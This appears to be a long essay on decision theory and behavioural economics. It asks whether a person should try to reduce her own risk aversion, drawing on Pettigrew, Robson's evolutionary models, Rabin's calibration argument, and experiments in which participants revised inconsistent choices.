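If later preferences count, a change can be justified simply because it produces a person who approves of it. Someone who took the pill that made him want to murder would be glad he took it. Pettigrew has a chapter on reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it", and one of his cases shows that such gladness may give little reason to make a choice. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she has the child now, she will love it and value having that child above having any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But if she waits, she will presumably be just as glad that she did, because she will love the other child.

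Cheragh has the opposite problem. She has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

Averaging gives later approval only part of the weight, but that part can still determine the recommendation. The founder, for example, scores her job at 50 and the company at 58. One pill would remove her fear and leave her scores alone. Another would make her so contented with her job that she scored it at 90. With equal weights for her present and later selves, staying in the job with the second pill averages 70, and founding the company averages 58. Once her later self gets more than a fifth of the weight, the rule recommends taking the second pill and staying rather than founding the company. Yet by her present preferences, that pill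 would only reconcile her to the option she thinks is worse.

Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to how a person should set the weights. She might reasonably give very little weight to a self that exists only because of a pill. She could also accept only changes that she favors given her present preferences. That would rule out both the contentment pill and the murder pill, but also many changes that people are glad to have gone through, such as becoming a parent when the life of a parent doesn't yet appeal to them.

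She doesn't have to settle this to decide about her fear. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and thinks he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. He already approves of the person he would become. The founder's wish is like his, provided that losing the fear would leave her scores unchanged. Her present and later selves would then both score the company at 58 and the job at 50, so it wouldn't matter how much weight she gave each self.

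## The comparison with sex and other evolved drives

One defence of risk aversion compares it with sexual desire. People want sex because ancestors who wanted it left more descendants. Couples who use contraception still want sex, even though they are preventing the result that explains the desire, and hardly anyone thinks they should get rid of the desire. By the same reasoning, if people are cautious because caution helped their ancestors leave descendants, that is no reason to get rid of caution.

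The comparison also supports the opposite side. People go on diets, take drugs that suppress their appetite, and leave the room when they are angry. A few ask a doctor for medicine to reduce sexual desire that distresses them. Hunger, anger and sexual desire all evolved, but few people think this obliges anyone to keep them at full strength. If the founder wants to be less afraid, the fact that fear helped her ancestors is no reason for her to stay afraid.

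These arguments are compatible. The fact that a preference evolved is no reason to reject it or to follow it, and a person can have evolved preferences that conflict. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students at Berkeley the same questions when they were calm and when they were sexually aroused. On a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), the average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated rose from 53 to 77. Aroused students also said they were more willing to have unsafe sex, and they tended to take more risks in questions about money. Only 24 students answered in both states, and all the choices were hypothetical. Still, a student who expects to care less about infection later can sensibly buy condoms now. He can't justify favoring his calm preferences by saying that they evolved, since his aroused preferences did too.

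### Why people want sex and not just descendants

Natural selection produced a desire for sex, although a desire for offspring would have been more direct. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, attributes this to people having too few children to learn by trial and error which ways of living produce the most.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which one option produces two offspring with a probability of two thirds and one offspring otherwise. The other option reverses these probabilities. Suppose an individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. She will commit to the worse option a third of the time. An individual who likes the better option from birth will always choose it, and will have more descendants on average.

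A liking for food or sex can therefore spread without anyone wanting the descendants that result, and caution could have spread the same way. The founder doesn't have to care how fast her family line grows, just as her ancestors didn't have to.

### How caution could evolve

In 1996, Robson published an influential model of how attitudes to risk evolve. A hypothetical population with two types of individual illustrates how it works. All of them reproduce asexually and pass their type on to their offspring. Members of the safe type have 2.2 offspring each on average, while members of the risky type have either 1 or 4 with equal probability.

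Suppose first that each risky individual's luck is separate. In a large population, about half of them have 1 offspring and half have 4, so the type multiplies by

(1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5

in every generation, and it outgrows the safe type.

Now suppose that all the risky individuals share the same luck, perhaps because they all depend on the same rains. The whole type multiplies by 4 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one. Over a long period about half the generations are good, so the growth per generation approaches

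√(1 × 4) = 2,

and the safe type wins. After ten generations, the difference is already large:

| Type | Long-run growth per generation | Descendants per original member after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Risky, separate luck | 2.5 | 9,537 |
| Risky, shared luck | 2 | 1,024, if five generations are good |

The risky type with shared luck also has an *average* of 9,537 descendants, but a few very lucky histories account for much of that average, as they did for the investor who staked all his money every time. This type is ahead of the safe type in about 38% of possible histories after ten generations and only about 10% after a hundred.

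In this model, selection favours individuals who are neutral about separate risks to their number of offspring but averse to shared ones. Someone with this attitude would care whether other people win and lose at the same time, but Ruth and Omar do not.

Someone who is risk-neutral about offspring can still be risk-averse about food or money. Suppose a forager's expected number of offspring is the square root of the food she gets. An even chance of 1 or 4 units of food then gives her 1.5 offspring on average, the same as 2.25 units for certain. If her preferences follow her expected offspring, she will choose 2.3 units for certain over this gamble, even though it averages 2.5 units. So selection could produce a curve like Ruth's even if each person's luck were independent of everyone else's.

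### How good is the evidence?

Robson and Robalino report a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino that tested the unusual prediction about shared risks. People chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if it missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25 boxes, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

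Participants took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, who all faced the same laser. Reluctance to gamble with other people's money may not be the reason, because participants were also more cautious when they chose only for themselves and the laser struck everyone at the same height. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung a participant's own stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

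The effect was statistically significant but small. Based on the utility curves the researchers fitted to people's choices for the whole group, someone who valued the £100 coin toss at £39.09 when she was alone would value it at about £38.50 when others shared her luck. The survival of the 30 strangers in the laboratory was not at stake, so the experiment supports the model only if people facing small shared dangers apply a rule suited to large ones.

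The theory is also less settled than the example suggests. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models births and deaths as happening continuously instead of once per generation. If birth and death rates are the same at every age, long-run growth depends only on the average rate, so fluctuations that affect everyone do not slow it. When the rates vary with age, such fluctuations usually do slow growth, but not always. *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) identifies conditions under which a shared risk to fertility speeds up growth if it affects the young and slows growth if it affects the old.

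Selection also doesn't have to favour one level of caution for everyone. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives an example in which each individual can have 1 offspring for certain or take a gamble with equal odds of 4 or 0.25, where everyone who gambles gets the same result. If everyone plays safe, the population doesn't grow. If everyone gambles, it doesn't grow in the long run either, since √(4 × 0.25) = 1. But if half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation.

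The same is true of the choice between 2.2 offspring and a shared gamble on 1 or 4. A population does best if about 31% of its members gamble in each generation, which raises its growth per generation from a factor of 2.2 to about 2.25. If human attitudes to risk evolved like this, some people are bold and others cautious because the mixture did well. The founder couldn't work out from this whether she ought to be bold or cautious.

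### What the models imply about modern risks

In *Evolved Preferences*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1997) suggested that Robson's result might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. Car accidents kill people a few at a time, while a plague threatens a whole population at once. Another possible explanation is that plagues and wars are more vivid than heart attacks. Vividness, unlike shared luck, can also explain why people overpaid for terrorism insurance.

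The founder's risk is mostly her own. If her company fails because customers prefer a competitor's product, the failure won't ruin her neighbours or cousins. Robson's model therefore gives no evolutionary reason for her to be more cautious about this risk than she would be just from needing the first £20,000 a year more than the next. A recession is different because it could close her company and put her relatives out of work in the same year.

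Even if the model did predict exactly the caution she feels, it would show only which attitude used to produce the most descendants. A couple who want two children don't think they are failing because they could have had six. If the founder doesn't care about maximising her descendants, an attitude's effect on their number gives her no reason to adopt it or give it up.

A fixed level of caution is hard to defend even by the standards of natural selection. Robson and Robalino show that a type whose members can recognise their conditions and choose gambles to suit them outgrows any type that always makes the same choice. They compare this with female red squirrels in North America, which began to breed 18 days earlier on average when a warmer climate gave them more spruce cones.

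The history of the founder's fear could still matter in another way, because she may be treating the fear as evidence of danger. Hunter-gatherers shared meat across the whole band, so suppose that people came to dread public failure because losing the band's goodwill could mean going hungry. The founder would then feel this dread whether or not a failed company could do her serious harm, so she should give it less weight as a warning. Learning this would correct her estimate of the danger without showing that she was wrong to want safety from real dangers. Sexual desire isn't an estimate of anything, so learning how it evolved doesn't correct it in this way.

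### "Terminal Bias"

nyan_sandwich (2012), in *Terminal Bias*, a post on LessWrong, argued that people mistake some of their biases for values. The first example is risk aversion, and its origin is part of the argument against it. In a note added to the post, nyan_sandwich explained that "risk aversion" here means minimax, an extreme form of caution in which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. By this rule the founder's company is worth 30, the score for failure, and she should keep her job even if the chance of success is 99%.

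Minimax works well in chess, where the opponent wants the worst outcome for you, and it takes much less calculation than weighing every possibility by its probability. The post cites theories that human intelligence evolved for outwitting rivals in complicated social games. If so, people's caution isn't surprising. But customers and the weather aren't trying to make the founder fail, so a rule that suits chess may serve her badly. nyan_sandwich concluded that risk aversion is a shortcut people have mistaken for something they value, and that they should replace it with expected utility.

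The post then treats the desire for justice the same way. Punishing people who cheat helps keep others honest, which could explain why people want wrongdoers to suffer. If a two-month course would reliably turn a murderer into a good citizen, nyan_sandwich would send him on it, and thinks that anyone who insists on prison has mistaken a means for an end.

Love is harder to dismiss. It too has a plausible evolutionary history, and game theory might suggest a more efficient way to find and keep a mate. Yet nyan_sandwich found the idea of replacing love frightening. So a preference's evolutionary origin can't be enough to show that it is a bias, even when there is a more efficient substitute.

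The post eventually solved this by placing biases and values on one scale. People should override a preference if it matters little to them and sabotages things that matter more. On this test, love is close to a value because it matters a lot and usually doesn't conflict with the other things people care about, while risk aversion is closer to a bias.

One reader answered, "Love does sabotage my other values", and mentioned career sacrifices they didn't regret. nyan_sandwich replied that every value uses time and energy that could have gone elsewhere, but that risk aversion and anger damage a person's ability to decide where they should go. Another reader pointed out that a diet sabotages the desire for ice cream. nyan_sandwich accepted that either desire could count as the bias, depending on which the person cares about more. The reader thought this missed the difference between having conflicting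 goals and pursuing one's goals badly. Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take has a bias, whatever the job is for.

The distinction between a cost and damage works well for the founder whose fear is not part of her considered ranking. A person may lose a promotion because of love, but in return he gets a life with someone he loves. The founder loses 8 points on her own scale because of her fear, and gets nothing she wants for it.

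This test doesn't settle Omar's case. When he takes £30 for sure over the £100 toss, he gives up £20 of average winnings to be certain of not ending up with nothing. If that certainty is worth having, the £20 is a sacrifice he makes for it, like the lost promotion. If it isn't, his caution has damaged his judgment. To apply the test, we must already know whether a person may reasonably care more about the worst outcome, which is what Buchak and defenders of expected utility disagree about.

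Another proposal in the thread was that values concern outcomes and biases concern ways of thinking. This would make love a value and Omar's weighting a bias. But averaging outcomes by their probabilities is also a way of thinking, so the proposal can't show that averaging is the right one.

### Is safety wanted for its own sake?

The comparison with sex has a more basic weakness. People want sex for itself, whereas an attitude to risk ranks ways of getting other things. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this distinction with someone who wants to give his sister penicillin. He wants to give it only as a means, since he would fight to keep it away from her if he came to believe it would kill her. He wants her to live whether or not anything else follows. The essay adds that even this desire could give way, for instance if saving her would destroy the Earth. A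 better test of whether people want something for itself is whether any of the desire remains once the usual benefits are gone, not whether it outweighs everything else.

Sexual desire easily passes such a test, since it persists when contraception prevents conception. A similar test for risk aversion is to remove the loss and keep the uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ruth's £50 comes in a red envelope or a blue one. Neither she nor Omar minds the toss, because neither outcome is worse. Their caution disappears when nothing is at stake, and in this respect it resembles the wish to give penicillin.

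Some people want certainty for its own sake. A woman who hates surprises might pay to learn which of two equally good presents she will get. Others want the peace of mind of knowing they can pay next year's rent. One reader of *Terminal Bias* wanted the safety and stability that risk aversion brings. These are desires for a kind of life, much as sexual desire is a desire for a kind of experience, and an evolved origin is no argument against either. But they should be counted in the scores for the outcomes. The reader described risk aversion as a means of getting the safety they wanted.

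Stefánsson and Bradley's view makes the contrast with sex less sharp. If an attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are spread, Omar may want his chances to be spread in a certain way, and not merely want money. This is plausible, since a father whose son has run across a motorway unhurt is still upset that he did it. But the father is upset because his son could have died. People can want sex without thinking of children, but wanting safety means wanting safety *from* something, so there is no reason for caution if the danger turns out not to exist.

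So sexual desire and risk aversion still differ partly. Learning that a contraceptive works gives a couple no reason to want sex less. But a homeowner has reason to worry less about fire if he learns that his insurer would replace everything he could lose and that his alarm would wake the family in plenty of time. If he still lies awake, he is unlikely to value his fear as the couple value their desire, and he would probably be glad to sleep.

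Another reader of the thread suggested that this can be hard to see in oneself because people may have two motives for avoiding reckless gambles. They can work out that such a gamble threatens what they care about, but they may also have evolved a direct dislike of it, as a safeguard in case they fail to work that out. If asked why she is cautious, the founder could truthfully mention her savings or say that she just doesn't like taking chances. She would still dislike taking chances if her savings were safe.

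Pain may be a closer comparison to the founder's fear than sex is. Pain also evolved, and it is unpleasant in itself. Few people would want to lose it altogether, because those who are born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. But patients accept an anaesthetic before an operation without thinking that they are betraying a value, since the surgeon already knows about the problem and they don't need pain to warn them of it. The founder is in a similar position once she has checked the odds and decided to resign. She could dull her fear for the week she resigns and still want it back afterwards, so that she reads the lease on her first office carefully.

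## Whether risk-averse choices are preferences or mistakes

Suppose Ruth takes £20 for sure instead of the £100 coin toss because she thinks the coin is weighted against her. By her own square-root curve, a fair toss is worth £25, so she takes the toss once she learns that the coin is fair. She now acts less cautiously, but she hasn't overridden or changed a preference, because she always preferred a fair toss to £20. The objection that it is incoherent to oppose one's own preferences therefore doesn't apply.

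Economists have tried to find out how much of people's actual caution is a mistake. Some have calculated what else a person would have to prefer if her cautious choices were correct. Others have shown people the inconsistencies in their own choices and let them choose again.

### What a small refusal implies

Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin (2000) argues in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that concave utility can't be the reason. If a person maximises expected utility and would turn down this bet at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

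The proof assumes only that she always wants more money and that no dollar is worth more to her than the one before it. Let r be the utility she would lose if she lost $100 now.

1. She turns down the bet, so gaining $110 would add at most r.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would turn it down again. A second $110 would therefore add no more than the last $100 she would then have. That $100 is the later part of the first $110, so it is worth at most 10/11 of it. The second $110 adds at most 10/11 of r.
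3. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before. However much she wins, her gain in utility can't exceed r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.
4. If she were $200 poorer, she would still turn down the bet, so losing another $100 would cost her at least as much as gaining $110 would add. Those 110 dollars lie lower on her curve than the last $100 she has now, so they are worth at least 1.1r. The cost of losing $100 therefore grows by at least a tenth each time she becomes $200 poorer.
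5. Losing $1,000 means losing $100 ten times. The total cost is at least 2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2r.

The loss would lower her utility by at least 12.2r and no prize can raise it by more than 11r, so she refuses to risk $1,000 even for a billion.

A similar result follows from assuming that she would turn down the small bet over a limited range of wealth, rather than however rich she was. Suppose she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, and assume nothing about her above that level except that her curve never bends upward. Rabin calculates that with $340,000 she would turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

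Ruth avoids the problem because she isn't that cautious about small sums. With her curve, she would refuse to risk losing £100 to win £110 only if she owned less than about £551 in total. Someone with a house and a pension who refuses the same bet must have another reason.

Several explanations could account for refusing the small bet. Omar, who gives extra weight to worse outcomes, values the bet at −£47.50 and refuses it, but would risk £1,000 for a gain of more than £3,000. Ines would refuse because her £25 worth of dread outweighs an average gain of £5. If her dread stayed the same at higher stakes, she would risk £1,000 to gain £1,100. Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion. Someone who minds losing a pound two and a half times as much as she enjoys gaining one will refuse the small bet, but will risk £1,000 for a gain of more than £2,500.

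So Rabin's result rules out one explanation of small-scale caution, and it weakens any defence of such caution that relies on money mattering less to the rich. It does not show that the caution is a mistake. Giving up expected utility may not avoid the problem, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) reports that similar arguments apply to other theories of choice under risk.

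### Samuelson's hundred bets

A colleague of Paul Samuelson's turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved in 1963 that these choices are inconsistent if the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at any wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 bets, he would refuse the last one whatever had happened so far, so he must prefer 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

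Samuelson and Rabin disagree about which of the colleague's answers was the mistake. The hundred bets pay $5,000 on average. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer of them, which happens about once in 2,300 times, and he would lose more than $1,000 only about once in 62,000. Samuelson thought people go wrong by treating such tiny chances as zero. Rabin finds this absurd. For a utility curve to explain why the colleague refused the single bet, a dollar would have to matter to him 800 quintillion times as much if he were $10,000 poorer.

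Rabin thinks the colleague was right to want the hundred bets, and that he refused a single bet because of loss aversion and a habit of judging each risk as if it were the only one he would ever face. A person with this habit might refuse the bet every day for a hundred days, although she would accept all hundred at once. Omar had the same trouble with just two bets.

Not everybody finds the hundred bets attractive, however. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, report what the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found when they asked three groups of people:

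| Group | Would take one bet | Would take a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Evening MBA students | 64% | 75% |
| Visitors to a coffee shop | 43% | 66% |
| Undergraduates | 77% | 50% |

The undergraduates liked the bet less when they could repeat it. Benartzi and Thaler suspected that people misjudge how repeating a bet changes the odds, so they offered undergraduates a series of 150 gambles for real money. The series paid $6 on average, with a 1 in 300 chance of losing anything. Only 49% accepted, and on average participants put the chance of losing at 1 in 4. When participants saw a chart of how likely each total was, 90% accepted.

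These students resemble Ruth with her misjudged coin. The picture contained only odds and payoffs, so those who accepted after seeing it had apparently corrected a belief and kept the same preferences. (Even experts slip here. Rabin and Bazerman put the chance of losing on Samuelson's hundred bets at 1 in 700, but the standard formula for repeated coin tosses confirms Rabin's earlier figure of 1 in 2,300.)

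### Should people ignore modest risks?

Rabin and Bazerman conclude that people should choose what is best on average unless the worst outcome would be terrible. They advise against buying extended warranties, for example, because sellers pay out only about 20% of what they collect. A woman who buys fifty warranties at $100 each spends $5,000 and can expect about $1,000 back. She may even be more exposed to risk, since she has less in savings when she gets a doctor's bill that no warranty covers.

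They insist that nobody has to change her true risk preferences to follow this advice. People's intuitive decisions, they think, are mistakes by the standard of their own goals. Their best evidence comes from a pair of choices that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put to people in 1986, which Rabin and Bazerman adapt slightly:

- Choose between (a) a sure gain of $240 and (b) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
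- Choose between (c) a sure loss of $750 and (d) a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 84% of participants chose (a) over (b) and 87% chose (d) over (c). But (a) and (d) together amount to a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240, while (b) and (c) together amount to a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose (b) and (c). When Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later gave people a version with smaller stakes and asked them to compare the combined gambles directly, nobody chose the worse one.

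Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose (b) and (c) over (a) and (d), whatever their attitude to risk, so the popular pair, (a) and (d), is a mistake. But caution isn't obviously the mistake, because people chose safety when they stood to gain and took a risk to avoid a sure loss. Someone who chose safely both times would pick (a) and (c), for a certain loss of $510, and neither of the two pairs above beats that in every case.

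Two choices can together waste money even if neither involves taking a bad gamble. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive who gives up a sure profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. At her next meeting, she turns down an even chance of losing $6 million or gaining $10 million. Her two decisions give the firm an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. Reversing both would have given it an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. But she could also avoid the waste by being equally cautious in both meetings, which might mean taking the sure $70 million and refusing the second gamble.

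The case for being nearly neutral about modest risks must therefore rely on independent risks cancelling out over a lifetime. That argument works well for Omar, who accepts most favourable small bets once he considers them together.

It works less well for someone who minds each loss as it happens. A hundred of Samuelson's bets would involve about fifty losses, and if each one ruined her afternoon, an overall gain might not make up for them. Rabin and Bazerman accept that a traveller who would be miserable for her whole holiday without insurance on the rental car may sensibly buy it, even if she could afford the repairs. They also cite Botond Kőszegi and Rabin's argument that real unhappiness at bad news can explain much of people's caution without assuming they are making a mistake.

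They still suggest a few ways for the unhappy traveller to mind losses less, such as thinking about what a loss would actually stop her from buying, or looking at her investments less often. If she succeeds, losses will feel different to her, so she will have done more than correct an error of arithmetic. Their claim that people can keep their preferences is therefore right about anyone who cares only about totals, but it is right about her only if her feelings about losses don't count as preferences. They make much less allowance for managers, who would be protecting their own peace of mind at the shareholders' expense.

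The founder could accept all of this and still keep her job. Rabin and Bazerman think it is wise to pay something to avoid life-changing losses, and losing a career and several years' income is far more serious than losing the price of a washing machine.

### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Retirement savings involve enough money for concave utility to be a sensible explanation of caution. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about how to invest for retirement, where each outcome was the income they would have every year from age 65.

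All the choices came from a single decision tree. At 35, the investor picks either a safe portfolio or a risky one. If she picks the risky one, it does well or badly with equal chances, and at 50 she again chooses between a safe option and a risky one. Benjamin and colleagues presented parts of this tree in seven ways. Participants sometimes chose a complete plan in advance and sometimes decided what to do at 50 as if they had already reached that age. They saw gambles either in two stages or as just the overall chance of each income.

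These differences in presentation shouldn't matter to someone who maximises expected utility, but they changed the students' choices a good deal. In one comparison, 25% of students chose a plan when they saw it as a two-stage gamble, and 43% chose it when they saw the same overall chances in one stage.

The researchers then showed each participant pairs of her choices that didn't match. She could say that it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, or that her choices should be the same, in which case she could change either of them. If she had ranked options in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, the researchers showed her those too, and she could put them in order. Each participant went through two rounds of this. Of the 275 students whom the researchers invited back, 237 returned two to four weeks later and did it all again.

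Among those 237, the results changed as follows:

| | First choices | End of the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched choices, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Mismatches between one-stage and two-stage versions | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Circular rankings, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Omar would break one of the rules they tested. Before he makes his first bet, his best plan is to bet again if he loses, but once he has lost he would rather stop. By the end, the students broke this rule in at most 11% of possible cases, which suggests that few of them wanted to keep this feature of his attitude.

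One kind of mismatch didn't become rarer. Some participants chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had given up a safe income at 35 to reach that choice. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at first and 14.2% at the end. They may have been comparing each outcome with the income they had given up, and may not have wanted to stop. But about as many became more cautious after giving up the safe income as became bolder, so no simple theory of such comparisons fits them all.

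After correcting themselves, the students chose riskier options slightly more often. But the utility curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the choices showed no systematic change in risk aversion. Instead, the variance of the random error fell by about 70%. The typical student's curve was only slightly more cautious than Ruth's, and for someone with that curve the riskier option was better in nearly all the pairs on offer. Random errors therefore tended to be choices of the safer option, which looked like caution. The same errors would have looked like recklessness if the risky options had paid less.

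So the students' mistakes were real, but correcting them mostly made the students more consistent and not much bolder. Benjamin and colleagues add that this conclusion depends on their statistical model, and that older people, who tend to be more cautious, might respond differently.

### Changing the choice or changing the rule

A participant who notices a conflict might decide that the rule is wrong, not her choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants do this, with real money at stake, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first selected rules that they wanted their decisions to follow. Each rule made later choices for the participant based on her earlier ones. If she preferred A to B and B to C, the transitivity rule would choose A over C. She then chose between lotteries herself, and if any of her choices broke a rule she had selected, she could change the choice, drop the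 rule, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran this experiment with 224 people at Ohio State University and a shorter version with 500 people online.

Benjamin and colleagues summarise the results from a 2020 draft. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When a choice and a rule conflicted, they changed the choice in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and did both in 3%. In the other 37%, they left the conflict unresolved.

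People who resolved a conflict were therefore much more likely to treat the choice as the mistake. In a Caltech article, Kirby Nielsen admits that this is an odd conclusion for an economist, saying it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who picked apples that she actually likes oranges more. Her experiment has the advantage that the participants, not the economists, decided what counted as a mistake.

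But participants gave less support to independence, the rule that what two gambles share shouldn't affect the choice between them. This is the rule that matters most for Omar. When participants selected it and then broke it, they changed their choice and kept the rule only 34% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues also suspect that a neatly stated rule is seductive. Someone who sees only the rule may not think of her reasons for breaking it, such as the regret she would feel if she gave up a certain prize and won nothing.

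Slovic and Tversky (1974) had earlier given people those reasons. They used Allais's problem, in which many people prefer the safer option only when it is certain to pay. Many participants kept their original choices after reading an argument that these choices broke the independence condition. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for and against independence before they chose. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, but in Allais's problem most of them then chose as independence requires.

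These studies were small and used hypothetical choices, but their main finding has held up. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people who had a financial reason to choose what they really wanted. Explaining the principle's appeal again failed to eliminate the choices that violated it.

Results seem to depend on how experimenters present the principles to people. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the principles of decision theory with business executives individually, for about half an hour each, and most of their choices were consistent with the principles either before the discussion or after it. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest another reason for the stubbornness that Slovic and Tversky found, that independence is hard to understand when stated in general terms.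 So they split it into six simpler rules, and their participants came to follow five of the six more often.

Both explanations could be partly right. Some people who make Allais's choices have probably made a mistake by their own standards, because they missed the point of the argument and would change their minds if they saw it in a simpler form. Others understand the argument but care more about certainty than it allows, so their choices aren't mistakes by their own standards.

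### Are the revised choices any truer?

In *Escaping Paternalism*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue against policies that steer people toward what they supposedly really want. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, they write that the preferences paternalists call true are "often just as questionable on behavioral grounds, if not more so". If a student's first choice depended on how the survey presented the options, her revised choice may also depend on how the survey asked her to revise.

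In one of their examples, workers receive paid holiday under a new default rule and then resist giving it up. They may just be clinging to what they have, in which case they would have resisted losing the old arrangement too. A supporter of the rule therefore can't take their resistance as proof that they wanted the holiday all along. Similarly, a student who stays with her revised choices could just be sticking with her latest answer.

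Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that consistency is worth much in itself. They cite a study in which 881 people chose between money now and money later. The inconsistent people earned more, because the consistent ones were consistently impatient. The same could happen with risk, since a woman who insures her house but not her bicycle might become consistent by insuring everything she owns. Rizzo and Whitman see nothing irrational in loss aversion, which they regard as a taste like any other. Caplan disagrees. He accepts that a parent can reasonably love his particular children, but thinks it silly to become attached to a particular bag of peaches.

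Benjamin and colleagues concede that their method assumes, without testing, that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would want after full deliberation and without errors. They offer some evidence for this. If participants had revised their choices only to make them consistent with one another, they might have settled on different preferences in the two sessions. Instead, their revised choices agreed across sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their first choices. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and more than a quarter of the revised choices still differed.

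Participants may also have revised their choices to please the experimenters. To guard against this, Benjamin and colleagues mixed in pairs of choices that already matched and asked the same question about them. Participants changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the mismatched pairs, so being asked was not enough to make them change. The researchers also let participants keep both choices or reverse both, and did not lecture them about the rules. In only about 1% of the explanations for a revision did participants say they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted.

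These precautions don't fully remove the worry. A participant who wanted to please the experimenters could easily have guessed that they should fix mismatches and leave matching pairs alone. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling participants that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, since "but" hints at an error. They suggest that future experimenters ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back. If many did, Rizzo and Whitman's suspicion would look much stronger.

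Not all of the participants' explanations fit the view that their first choices were mistakes. When they changed a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second explanation to mean that the participants had come to understand their preferences better. It could also be literally true, in which case these participants changed their preferences by thinking about them.

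Even then, the argument against changing one's own preferences would have little force against some of them, because its proof assumes a utility function that ranks a person's options. A student who ranks her plans in a circle, so that she always likes another plan better than the one she picks, has no such function. She can't follow her present ranking until she gives up part of it, and the ranking doesn't determine which part.

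The founder may be in a similar position if she prefers the company when she compares the two lives but prefers the job whenever she opens her resignation letter. She could try a version of the experiment herself by writing down both judgments with her reasons, deciding between them, and repeating the exercise three weeks later without looking at her notes. If she chooses the company both times, for much the same reasons, she has some evidence that her caution is a mistake by her own standards. If her answer changes, she should be slow to call either answer her true preference.

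## Whether people can become less risk-averse, and what changes when they do

In an online discussion about whether people should take more risks, one commenter defended loss aversion, arguing that a person who would feel worse about losing $10 than good about gaining $100 is right to refuse a coin flip between the two. That person might be better off if losses hurt less, but the commenter doubted that people can easily change their own utility functions, and thought the closest they could come was some kind of exposure therapy for losses. Someone else replied that they had never found it difficult, and that they had probably been loss-averse until it was pointed out to them but had not been since.

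The two commenters may disagree less than they thought. The second said that they changed when they learned something new or noticed an inconsistency. That can correct a mistake without changing how much a loss hurts. Their only exception was things people get emotionally attached to, such as pets, and they avoided becoming so attached to those. This prevents a preference from forming, which may be much easier than getting rid of one.

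### How much attitudes to risk change anyway

To know whether an exercise has made someone bolder, we need to know how much her answers would have changed without it. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined long-running surveys of 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the measured differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 when they chose between gambles.

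When a test of risk aversion has a reliability of 0.25, people who score as unusually cautious will, on average, score only a quarter as far from the mean if they retake it soon afterwards. A course to reduce risk aversion that enrolled only people with very cautious scores would therefore seem to work even if it had no effect.

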